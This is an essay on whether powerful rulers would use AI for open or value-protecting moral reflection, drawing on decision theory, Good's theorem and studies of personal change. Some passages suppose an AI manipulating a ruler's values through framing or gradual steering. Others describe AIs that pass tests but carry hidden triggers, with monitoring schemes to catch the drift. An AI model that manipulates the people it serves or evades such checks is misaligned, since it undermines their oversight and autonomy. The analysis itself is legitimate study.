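A better test is to ask people how much they will change and then measure how much they do. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. They measured personality and values in both groups, and general knowledge in the second. On average, participants predicted much less change than their later answers showed. They also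 remembered less change than had occurred, which makes it less likely that exaggerated memories explain the earlier result.

Some of the gap between measured and predicted change may be noise. People's answers to the same questions vary a little from one occasion to the next, even if the people themselves haven't changed. This inflates the measured change but has less effect on a prediction made in the same sitting as the first answers. Molouki and colleagues did not find the general pattern on a ten-item personality questionnaire, which gave more consistent answers on retesting than the five-item one they also used.

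Students expected to improve and rarely to get worse. In the first group, those whose average personality scores fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale over the year had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. Predictions about values went wrong in the same way, with larger errors among people whose values had weakened than among those whose values had strengthened. People seem to be worst at foreseeing the kind of change the nobleman feared, in which an ideal fades.

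The underestimate may still be small for most people. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, analysed a long-running American survey in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. They found that 36 percent expected too little change, 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent expected too much. Using the same survey, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people underestimated change on average. Both findings can be true. In Busseri and Harris's sample, people expected their ratings to change by 0.82 points on average, and the actual change was 0.97. Satisfaction isn't a value, though, and someone can become much happier or sadder without wanting different things.

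The newest study suggests that people overrate the stability of human character in general, not only their own. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change in the average person between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated personality traits among the most stable. But in surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, average levels of these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and often more.

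The same surveys offer some reassurance to a religious ruler. Wright and colleagues tracked 32 characteristics and added up the rises and falls in each one's average level over a lifetime. The importance people gave to religion changed least. These averages can hide changes in individuals, since converts and people who lose their faith cancel out. But a ruler who expects ordinary ageing to leave her faith intact may be right. She would have much less reason to expect it to survive the equivalent of a million years of thought, which nobody has experienced.

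### The changes that people resist

People seem not to expect much change in themselves, but they dislike some changes when asked about them. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols ran five experiments on which mental changes would make someone a different person. Participants thought moral traits mattered most, ahead of memory, and perception mattered least. If rulers think likewise, they would expect losing their sense of right and wrong to change who they are more than losing their sight would.

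In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found a similar pattern when they asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But this difference disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling people to be who they were rather than as enhancing them.

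That result fits research on the idea of a "true self", which Molouki and colleagues summarise. People tend to see improvements in someone as part of that person's core identity, and declines as foreign to it. So people may welcome a large change in their values if they see it as growth, but may be alarmed by a much smaller change that seems to come from outside.

Together, the two bodies of research suggest that many people would object to losing their central values but do not expect to lose them. Such people have little reason to seek protection for those values, so a ruler who is not at all open-minded could still choose open reflection. She might forbid her AI to tamper with her brain, yet let it discuss theology with her every evening for thirty years, because she assumes that her faith will survive the conversations.

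None of these studies tested rulers. The closest, *Evidence of an 'End of History Illusion' in the Work Motivations* (Van Ryzin, 2016), compared what people working in public service remembered of their motives ten years earlier with what others predicted for ten years ahead. But working for a government is very different from controlling one. Rulers might be even more certain of themselves than other people, because they rose to power with their present convictions and have heard mostly praise for them since. On the other hand, a ruler who has watched former comrades abandon the cause may worry about change much more than a student does. At least some past rulers did worry, since they took measures to keep values from changing, though they worried mostly about the values of their subjects and successors.

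### What if an AI forecast the change?

A ruler with a capable AI could ask it how she might change instead of relying on her own sense. In the earlier example, sending away her sceptical advisers was worthwhile only if she had more than about a 21 percent chance of losing her faith without protection. If she puts that chance at 5 percent, she will keep them. If the AI then estimates it at 40 percent, and she believes the estimate, she should send them away. Her decision changes because she now thinks her faith is at greater risk, though she wants the same things as before.

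A ruler may not believe an AI's forecast of how her values will change. Pronin and Kugler found in 2010 that people regard their own decisions as less predictable than a roommate's, and *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* later repeated the experiment. Quoidbach and colleagues offer two explanations for why people underestimate how much they will change, and each suggests a different reaction to the forecast. If people can't picture the change, a detailed forecast should help, since the AI could describe the ruler's future opinions or even let her question a simulation of her older self. If people underestimate change because they think their present values are admirable, she has a motive to dismiss the forecast. The AI could win her trust by first predicting smaller things, such as what she will think of her new finance minister in a year.

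Even if she believed the forecast, she might not mind, depending largely on how the AI described the change. "You will lose your faith" and "you will understand your faith well enough to see past it" could describe the same future, and the drug study suggests that people would respond to the two very differently. An AI trying to get her to reflect openly, or a minister who controlled what it told her, could take advantage of this.

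The AI might also explain why she would change her mind. A good enough explanation could convince her immediately, and she would no longer have the old value to protect. To avoid that, she could ask to hear the conclusion without the arguments. She would then learn that her future self will close the churches, but not why, and would probably find that self as alien as the nobleman found his.

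## When would a ruler prefer reflection that protects current values?

How much that forecast should trouble her depends on why she wanted the churches open. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish wanting particular things that one thinks are good from wanting whatever is good. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that nothing she could do would be better. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she wants the good *de re* (Latin for "of the thing"). If she would switch, she wants it *de dicto* ("of what is said"), and she may also try to find out whether something else is better.

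The distinction between de re and de dicto also applies outside ethics. Suppose Bob asks to speak to the manager. He wants the manager de re if the manager is his friend and no one else will do, and de dicto if he has a complaint for whoever holds the job.

As long as the religious ruler believes, wanting what is good and wanting her religion for its own sake lead her to the same policies, so she may not know which motive she has. She could ask herself whether she would still want the country to keep the religion if it turned out to be false, or true but less important than something else. If so, she wants the religion for its own sake, and if not, she wants what is good, whatever that is. She may have both motives, and then she has to decide how much each matters to her.

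Some philosophers distrust the de dicto motive and call it a fetish. A man who visits a sick friend because visiting is good, rather than because he cares about the friend, seems to care about the wrong thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, people are unlikely to reach one by accident, so somebody may have to aim at the good as such.

### What three rulers would protect

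If the religious ruler's motive is de re, she would hold the faith fixed and let the AI work on everything else. She gains whenever it finds a better way to serve the faith, but by her present standard she can only lose when it questions whether to serve the faith at all.

A self-interested ruler wants his own life to go well, so an inquiry into what is good overall would be of no use to him, even if every AI agreed on the answer. But he can be wrong about what is good for him. He may want palaces and statues when friends would make him happier. On many subjectivist theories, as Dorsey describes them, a person's good depends on what they would desire with full information or full experience, rather than on what they desire now. A ruler who accepted such a theory could let the AI question nearly all his tastes, and would fix only the rule that the benefits go to him.

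Even that rule would limit his reflection. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best experiences may be so alien that most people could not have them and remain themselves, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If the AI recommended such experiences, he would have to decide whether the being who enjoyed them would still be him.

A conscientious ruler wants whatever is best. She may start with the same beliefs as the religious ruler, but if she learned that the country would be better off without its church, disestablishing it would serve her goal. She still has reason to protect her motive to do what is best. If reflection left her with flawless moral beliefs but no wish to act on them, she would have failed by her present standard as badly as a believer who lost her faith. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies to her too,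 but it gives her reason to hold much less fixed.

### A model for the religious ruler

The numbers in this model are invented. They score how well the future satisfies the ruler's present values, and a higher score is better.

If she doesn't reflect, the future scores 50, because she will misunderstand her doctrine and choose poor ways of serving it. Protected reflection removes those errors and scores 80. Open reflection also removes them, so it scores 80 if her values stay the same. If her values change, she will use her improved understanding to pursue something else, and the score falls to 20.

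Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that open reflection changes her values. Its expected score is then

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56

She prefers protected reflection by 24 points. But she would still rather reflect openly than not at all, because the better understanding is worth more to her than the risk. Above a 50 percent chance of change, she does better to leave the AI's questions alone. A ruler who could not arrange protection might therefore refuse to reflect, even if she would gladly do so with her faith secure.

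The same numbers apply if the self-interested ruler fears becoming an altruist. By his present standard, a later self who gave the palaces away would score 20, no matter how happy that self was to do it.

### When the change might be an improvement

The conscientious ruler can't score the options this way, because a future isn't worse just because it departs from her present opinions. She wants to score each future by how good it really is, which she doesn't know but can form expectations about. By this standard, some changes in her values would be corrections, which remove a mistake, and others would be corruptions, which introduce one.

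Suppose protected reflection still scores 80. A correction gains 80 points over protection, for a score of 160, because her present values were missing half of what mattered. A corruption loses 60 points, for a score of 20. Let r be the probability that a change, if one happens, is a correction. Compared with protection, each change is then worth on average

80r − 60(1 − r)

This is positive only if r is greater than 60/(60 + 80), or about 43 percent. The chance that a change happens at all affects how much is at stake, but not which option is better.

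At r = 0.3, open reflection loses 18 points per change, so she prefers protection to open reflection. She might do better with a test that each change must pass. Suppose the test stops 80 percent of corruptions and 50 percent of corrections. The corrections that get through add 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12 points per change, and the corruptions subtract 0.7 × 0.2 × 60 = 8.4. Screening therefore gains 3.6 points per change over protection. If the chance of a change is 40 percent, the expected scores are 72.8 for open reflection, 80 for protected reflection and 81.4 for screened reflection.

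| Chance that a change is a correction (r) | Open reflection, points per change relative to protection | Screened reflection, points per change relative to protection | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −46 | −6.8 | Protected |
| 30% | −18 | +3.6 | Screened |
| 50% | +10 | +14 | Screened |
| 70% | +38 | +24.4 | Open |

With these numbers, screening is best when r is between about 23 and 55 percent. So a ruler who fears drift and thinks most changes would be for the worse can still have good reason not to rule them all out. When r is 50 percent, open reflection beats protection, but adding the test is better still because it removes more harm than good.

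A test helps only if it can distinguish corrections from corruptions. At r = 0.3, screening beats protection only if corrections are at least 1.75 times as likely as corruptions to pass. A test that blocked half of all changes of both kinds would still leave a loss of 9 points, half the loss from open reflection.

Assuming that the test stops half of all corrections may not be too pessimistic, because many sound arguments may fail if the ruler has to accept each one herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an argument that would convince someone after millions of years of thought, with a much greater intellect, may not convince them in an afternoon. They give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Whether a ruler could build a better test is a question about how to arrange reflection.

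### How the stakes change the answer

The threshold for r depends a lot on how much a correction could gain. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Suppose the conscientious ruler agrees, and thinks that protected reflection would score 80 when the best possible future would score 1,000. A correction that led to that future would gain 920 points. Open reflection would then beat protection whenever r was above about 6 percent, because she would have little to lose compared with what she could gain.

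But a future can also be much worse than worthless, for instance if it contains vast numbers of suffering minds. If a corruption could also lose 920 points, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. A ruler who thinks terrible outcomes matter more than wonderful ones would set it even higher.

Mixed motives raise the threshold too. Suppose a ruler cares equally about her faith and about what is good, whatever it is. By the standard of her faith, every change loses 60 points. By the standard of what is good, a change gains 80 points if it is right and loses 60 if it is wrong. If she averages the two, open reflection beats protection only when r is above about 86 percent. She may therefore sincerely want to do what is best and still refuse an inquiry that she expects to be right 80 percent of the time.

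### Why free information can do harm

The religious ruler's refusal conflicts with a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never does worse in expectation by collecting free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

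An example shows why. The religious ruler has to decide whether to keep her church schools. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they strengthen young people's faith and a 40 percent chance that they weaken it. By her present values, keeping them scores 80 if they strengthen it and 30 if they weaken it, while closing them scores 50 either way. If she has to decide now, she keeps them, for an expected score of 60. If a free study can first tell her which is true, she will keep them when they work and close them when they don't. That scores

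0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68

In general, let A be an act, e a possible finding and U the agent's utility function. Good's theorem is that

E[max over A of E(U(A) given e)] ≥ max over A of E[U(A)]

On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best act, while on the right she has to pick one act for all cases. The left side can't be smaller, because after learning e she could always do what she would have done without learning it. The two sides are equal if nothing she might learn would change her decision.

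The same U appears on both sides, and this is where the theorem stops applying to the religious ruler. If what she learns also changes what she wants, her later self will choose the best act by a new utility function, while her present self still judges the result by the old one. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that reading the study makes her doubt the whole enterprise, and that she would then close the churches along with the schools, for a score of 20. The study is now worth

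0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 20 = 48.8

This is less than the 60 she gets by deciding without the study. She should refuse it, even though it is free and accurate, whenever the chance of losing her faith is above about 17 percent.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that Good's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is certain she will respond properly to the evidence and then choose the best act. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusions from an experiment and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. By the religious ruler's present values, a later self who had lost her faith would be a milder case of the same problem, because she might understand the world perfectly and then use that knowledge against the church.

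So the information does harm only because of who will act on it. If a minister who was certain to stay devout read the study and made the decision, the ruler would get the full 68. Protected reflection works the same way, by letting the AI learn everything while still serving her present goals.

Economists have studied people who have no such minister. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone whose preferences shift over time and who is deciding how much to consume of something that may affect their future welfare. They can freely learn the size of the effect. If they can't commit in advance to how much they will later consume and learn, they may rationally stop learning. For example, a smoker who fears that cigarettes are very dangerous might avoid finding out more, because if the danger turned out to be moderate, a later self would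 smoke too much. A ruler who could bind her later self would not have this reason to stay ignorant.

### When reflection counts as learning

The conscientious ruler can change her opinions about what is good without changing her utility function, so Good's theorem could apply to her. If it does, she should never turn down free reflection.

It applies only if the ruler trusts the process. In Skyrms's precise version of this condition, she regards the coming change as learning if her present probability for a claim, given that her later self would assign it probability x, is also x. For instance, if she heard that after reflection she would be 90 percent sure that the state should cut its ties with the church, she would become 90 percent sure of it now. If she would instead conclude that something must have gone wrong with the AI, she doesn't regard the process as learning.

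Skyrms shows that, given this condition, the theorem requires almost no other assumptions about how beliefs change. It holds even for someone who will make no new observations and will only sit and think, hoping for a sudden insight. It therefore suits moral reflection, which often rearranges what a person already knows.

The condition also explains what a low value of r means. If the conscientious ruler regarded every change reflection might produce as learning, she would expect each one to be an improvement on average, and so could not put r below 43 percent in the model. If she sets r at 30 percent, she doesn't fully trust the procedure. She and someone who recommends open reflection then disagree about whether the procedure is reliable, though both may accept Good's theorem.

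She might also reject the theorem's way of weighing risks. Pettigrew notes that the result changes under some alternatives to expected utility theory, such as those that let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. A ruler who cared most about avoiding disaster could refuse to reflect even if she expected reflection to help on average.

### What could justify a value of r?

Bentham's Bulldog points to the many past societies that practised torture, oppressed people for their race or sex, or started needless wars, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. This is good evidence that a ruler's present values contain mistakes. But r is the chance that a change would remove a mistake, and it can be low even if the ruler's values are mistaken, because a random change usually won't correct them.

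Long reflection could be more random than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of it as partly a random walk. In a pure random walk, the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so a mind that thought for a hundred times as long would end up about ten times as far from where it began. It would be no more likely to approach the truth. An AI that offered a ruler a million years of thought would therefore also have to give her some reason to think that the thought would bring her closer to the truth.

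MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that because people judge the past by modern values, history would look like moral progress whatever values it had led to. They borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Most people today think that values have improved since the time of slavery, but this may be a weaker reason than it seems to expect further change to be for the better.

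Their example of the Mormon Church shows that a later generation's approval of a change proves little. The Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that forbade the practice. Many members in 1850 would have said this change corrupted the Church, but most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy and would call the change a correction. It may well have been right, but their approval is weak evidence that it was, because they grew up after the change and would probably have approved of the older rule if it had survived.

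A ruler might get better evidence by testing the AI's reasoning where she can check the answers. Habits of thought that work well in physics and mathematics, such as preferring simple theories, might work in ethics too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks why that success should carry over. Simplicity may be a good guide in science because the truth there is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, a method's success in physics doesn't show that it will succeed in ethics.

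The value of r should also depend on the kind of change, and it should be high when the change rests on a plain factual discovery. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is an unconscious robot. If Alfred learns the truth and stops caring about Doggo's happiness, nearly everyone, including Alfred, would call that a correction.

Persuasion that would have worked whatever its message deserves little weight. If an orator could have talked the ruler into any view, her holding this one is weak evidence for it. But Carlsmith observes that many ordinary attachments fail the same test. Someone who loves their home town would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

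The hardest cases are those where the way of reflecting has no obvious defect. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the book may think of it as brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it revealed a more compelling way to live. A ruler could know exactly how the book would change her and still not know whether to count the change as a correction.

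The ruler's choice also depends on what she compares the change with. Bentham's Bulldog argues that values will drift over long periods towards whatever spreads most easily unless people deliberately steer them. If that is right, and protection would eventually fail, reflection only has to be more reliable than unguided drift to be the better choice.

### If there are moral facts

So far we have treated r as though a change either is or isn't a correction. Whether that makes sense depends on what morality is, and so does whether a ruler who chooses protection is making a mistake.

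If moral realism is true, r measures how well a procedure finds moral facts. A conscientious ruler who protects false values fails to get what she wants, but her choice may still be reasonable, just as a doctor can be right to withhold an untested drug that would have worked. If the ruler has good reason to put r at 10 percent, protection is her best option, even though it may keep her from the truth.

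A ruler should be careful about what she treats as a sign that reflection has corrupted her. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as weird and even alien. If they are right, the fact that her future self would seem strange to her is only weak evidence that reflection has gone wrong. A test that rejected every conclusion she found repellent could block the most important corrections.

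The religious ruler is different because she wants to preserve her faith whether or not morality recommends it. If her faith should not govern the country, she acts wrongly by protecting it, but she doesn't necessarily reason badly. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a true moral claim, by definition, describes something one should care about, so if her preferences conflict with the facts, she should change her preferences. She could agree that she morally should change them and still not care. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that few people are in this position, because most who believe in moral facts also want to follow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would simply dislike what their more reflective selves recommended.

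Philosophers disagree about whether she could discover that she was wrong and remain unmoved. Internalists about moral judgment think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it, while externalists think someone can sincerely believe it and feel no such motivation. If the externalists are right, the religious ruler can let her AI investigate the moral facts freely, since the answer needn't affect what she does. If the internalists are right, learning the answer could change her goals, so she has a reason not to ask. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people's reluctance to hear a lecture on their duty to give to charity.

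### If the good depends on what one would value

Among anti-realists, subjectivists hold that what is good depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another, relative to a given person, exactly when that person prefers it. The religious ruler then makes no mistake by protecting her faith, unless she is wrong about some ordinary fact. Her basic preferences can't be wrong, so changing them wouldn't correct an error.

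Many subjectivists find that too simple, because people seem able to want the wrong things. They say instead that something is valuable for a person if that person would value it after being suitably idealised, for example by gaining full information, imagining the alternatives vividly and resolving contradictions. On this view, the ruler can be badly wrong about her faith. If her idealised self would give it up, it has no value for her in itself, and protecting it is a mistake by a standard that is in some sense her own. Bentham's Bulldog compares such a person to someone about to drink a liquid who would put it down if they knew it was poisoned.

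Open reflection could fail even if the result of the right idealisation determines what is good, because the process an AI ran would only be an attempt to copy that idealisation. In this case, r would be the chance that a change in the copy matched a change in the original. To estimate r, the ruler would first have to know what the right idealisation was.

Philosophers disagree about how the idealisation should work and whether subjectivists need it. Dorsey argues that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) objects to one account built on an idealised agent and defends a simpler form of subjectivism.

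### If no idealisation is privileged

Carlsmith argues that no single procedure for idealising a person has the authority to settle what is valuable for them. He considers three ways to choose one such procedure.

The facts might determine the right way to reflect if it simply meant giving the person full information, but a fully informed being would be nothing like a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the universe with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why, except to say that they are a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. It isn't clear that he should defer, any more than someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that began as the dog. Full information also wouldn't settle everything, since a mind that knew all the facts would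 still have to decide what to do when its values conflicted.

If the right procedure for reflection is whichever one the ruler now favours, she cannot be wrong about it. She may also be torn between procedures, just as she is torn between values. And it is hard to see why her opinions about procedures should always overrule her other opinions. Suppose she approved of a method that put consistency above everything, then learned that following it would mean giving up her faith to resolve a minor contradiction. She might reasonably reject the method and keep her faith.

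The remaining possibility is that her idealised attitudes determine the procedure. This is circular, because she would need a procedure to find out what those attitudes were, and the self produced by almost any procedure would approve of that procedure. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, she could still ask why she shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

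Carlsmith admits that this may matter less if most procedures lead to similar conclusions, and he thinks they would agree on at least some things. For example, few of his possible idealised selves would want to torture cats. If nearly every version of the religious ruler that the AI simulated dropped the ban on unbelievers in high office, but the versions split evenly over the religion itself, she would have much better grounds for changing the ban than for giving up the religion.

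A ruler with firm convictions can lose by reflecting without protecting her values if careful procedures don't all converge on one answer. Even if no answer is then better than any other, giving up her faith to follow an arbitrary procedure is a real loss by her own attitudes, if only those attitudes make an outcome good or bad for her. She has nothing to lose in this case only if she doesn't yet care much how her reflection turns out. If careful procedures do all converge, a ruler who protects her values will miss the answer they reach.

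Carlsmith sees idealised selves as possible advisers, and people have to choose how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. The religious ruler could likewise reject a self that did not value her church, without ignoring an authority she was bound to obey. By the same reasoning, a ruler who chose to follow such a self would not be making a mistake either.

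The value of r would then be partly up to her. She could still ask the AI how often a procedure led people to abandon their faith, or how often it relied on a false claim. But even with those figures, she would have to decide for herself which of the remaining changes to call corrections.

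## How could reflection be arranged to protect values, and would it work?

Once the ruler has decided which changes to rule out, she needs an arrangement that will keep preventing them, perhaps long after she has died or changed her mind. The simplest arrangement, described in MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay, combines a set of premises that nobody may question with advisers who already accept them. It needs no new technology, but any doctrine she leaves out of those premises can still change.

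In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls opinions that someone guards like this "convictions". Conservative reflection starts with many convictions and open-minded reflection with few or none. But even an open-minded person has to choose a procedure for reflecting, and Gloor thinks that choosing one already means forming convictions. So a ruler who didn't want to protect any of her opinions would still have to protect her way of reflecting.

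People may also protect their beliefs without meaning to. Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism & Epistemic Identity*, argues that when a belief is part of someone's identity, as religious and political beliefs often are, they may use reflection to defend it rather than test it. For example, a ruler could appoint brilliant critics of her church and listen to them for years, but mostly get better at answering them.

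Advisers who share a ruler's values often share her factual mistakes too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Russia's war policy as the product of one man, Vladimir Putin, whose fixed vision of the world filters out people who disagree and information that contradicts it. It says he believes that Ukraine's army is disintegrating and that the Russian economy can cope with anything. This is an outsider's reading of a secretive government, but if it is right, Putin is missing facts he needs even to get what he already wants. An AI adviser might avoid the problem by accepting the ruler's goals while correcting her about anything else. Human advisers find that harder, since disagreeing with a ruler about the facts can look like disloyalty.

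### Consulting the original

A written premise can't settle questions that its author never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought report gives the example of the Bible, whose authors left too little behind for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation (a detailed computer copy of a person's brain) or an AI that had questioned the ruler at length about how she would decide difficult cases.

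MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution. It would build an AI that understands the constitution and is designed to enforce it, give that AI the means to do so, and store copies in several places. The AIs that do the daily work would keep learning and changing, so someone would periodically reload the original AI to check that they still had the goals they started with. The original AI's values would stay fixed, but anything else could change with its approval. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

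Storing the judge would probably be the easy part. A computer can correct small errors by keeping several copies of each piece of data and using the version most of them share. A co-author of the lock-in report later estimated that keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years would take about 25 times the space, with five copies of every bit at each of five sites, as long as somebody kept replacing the hardware.

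Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a purpose-built AI judge would be easier to control than an emulated copy of the ruler, though she might want a copy of herself in that role. People's goals are partly about themselves, so several copies of one person could conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A copy might also keep the human tendency to change values under hunger, ageing or social pressure.

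A newly reloaded judge has had no time to drift, but someone has to brief it on the case, and the briefing could influence the ruling. The ruler could reload several copies and brief them differently, so one hears the bishops first and another hears the scientists first. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and then all of them could discuss the case. If their rulings depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, and they agree that the order shouldn't matter, the ruler has found a sign of drift.

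She could also have the copies vote. Suppose each judge has a 10 percent chance of giving a bad ruling for some accidental reason, independently of the rest. The majority on a panel of three would then rule badly about 3 percent of the time, and the majority on a panel of eleven about once in 3,400 rulings.

The working AIs need different treatment, because an AI that was reset every day would be bad at most jobs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting them whenever a task allows it and retesting them when it doesn't. An AI engineer, for example, could start from a trusted design with only the changes needed to give it the relevant skills. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea. This keeps the engineer's motives close to those already tested while letting it learn what its work requires.

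Tests might miss an AI that behaves well until it sees some input its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. So the institution might also need to inspect the AI's internal computations. With good enough tools, a supervisor could notice that an AI's goals had changed without reading the argument that changed them, and so would not risk being persuaded by it.

If one argument kept turning loyal AIs disloyal, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from the others. When a decision depended on that argument, the institution could choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best one. A more fearful institution could ban whole areas of philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would get far enough to find the incoherence. The most fearful would also stop technological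 development so that nobody ever faced a question the original values couldn't answer, though very little could then change.

### Altering the ruler's own mind

The ruler could also change herself. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds are code, but might become possible for biological people too, through changes to the brain.

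Fixing a belief causes more problems than fixing a preference. If a ruler fixed her belief that her scripture was genuine, any evidence of forgery would force her to reject the dating methods behind it, and then perhaps the physics behind those methods. If she instead fixed her wish for the country to keep the religion, she could accept that the scripture was forged and still fund the church. She would then be an unbeliever maintaining a faith for its own sake, which may not be what she intended.

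A dispute over *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), by Oliver Habryka, depends on the same difference. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they could learn and think as much as they liked. Habryka guesses that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief that mattered much for the future, because true beliefs are so useful. He thinks a religious zealot who wanted sinners to burn in hell would have to be extraordinarily committed to keep believing in hell after learning everything there is to know. One reader replied that by then the zealot might want hell for its own sake, as part of a just world, and could still want it after discovering that there is no God. If the reader is right, a ruler may not need to lock in her beliefs to keep the preferences that grew out of them.

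Self-modification can also lock in the wrong thing. MacAskill imagines a political extremist who proves their loyalty by adopting an irrevocable preference for their party over any other. The extremist would have to go on supporting the party even if it reversed every policy that had attracted them. MacAskill also describes a preference to obey a favoured religious teacher and to keep having that preference. Someone with this preference wouldn't want to remove it, so they would stay obedient, but everything else they value could change whenever the teacher did.

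These examples also suggest why people might do this even if they don't fear that their values will drift. MacAskill thinks there could be strong social pressure on people to make themselves unshakeably abhor views that their community finds unacceptable. If all of a ruler's ministers had made themselves permanently devout, the ruler might feel awkward about not doing the same.

### Change in small steps

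Arrangements that rely on the ruler's approval can fail if she changes a little at a time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi refusing $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi then accepts $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

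Gandhi then gets the same offer repeatedly. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, at 95 percent of his old reluctance, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't mind dropping to 90 percent. If every version of him is comfortable becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

The religious ruler could lose her faith in the same way. Suppose her devotion starts at 100 points, and she accepts any revision of her values that moves her no more than 5 points from her current position. Her AI first persuades her that services could be shorter, then that school prayers could be voluntary, then that an unbeliever could run the railways. After twelve steps of 5 points, her devotion is at 40. She has never broken her rule, though she would have been horrified at the start to see where she would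 end up.

She moves that far only because the steps all go the same way. If each step were equally likely to make her more or less devout, she would typically end up about 17 points from where she began (5 times the square root of 12). A loss of 60 points suggests that something is pushing her, such as a society that is becoming less religious or an adviser who is deliberately steering her.

Comparing each new version with the original would stop this. A rule that the ruler may never be more than 5 points from where she started would block the second step. But it would also block a large change that she had good reason to make, such as a 20-point shift from accepting the AI's discovery that a cruel law in her scripture is a mistranslation.

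| Who approves the change | Twelve steps of 5 points each | One sound discovery worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version, up to 5 points at a time | All twelve pass | Refused, unless someone splits it into four steps |
| The original, up to 5 points in total | Only the first passes | Refused |
| The original, after hearing the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Can pass |

The first rule allows slow corruption but blocks sudden correction, which is nearly the reverse of what she would want. The second is safe but stops her from learning anything important about her values. The third is the most attractive, but it works only if the original can follow the reasons and isn't corrupted by hearing them.

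Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit in advance to a stopping point. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The stopping point is arbitrary, but later versions of him will respect it only if it stands out from the points around it. Someone playing a computer game late at night, for example, will find it easier to stop at midnight than at ten past. After five pills, Gandhi will want to set a new limit at 90 percent, but if he takes a sixth, his friend will destroy his possessions.

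For a ruler, "no unbelievers in the cabinet" would be a better limit than "at least 95 percent as devout as today", because anyone can see when she has crossed it. Alexander suspects that the Catholic Church reasons similarly, keeping some traditional practices because giving them up would weaken people's respect for the rest. But a ruler nobody can remove would struggle to find a friend who could punish her for crossing the limit, so she might have to give that job to an AI she could not overrule.

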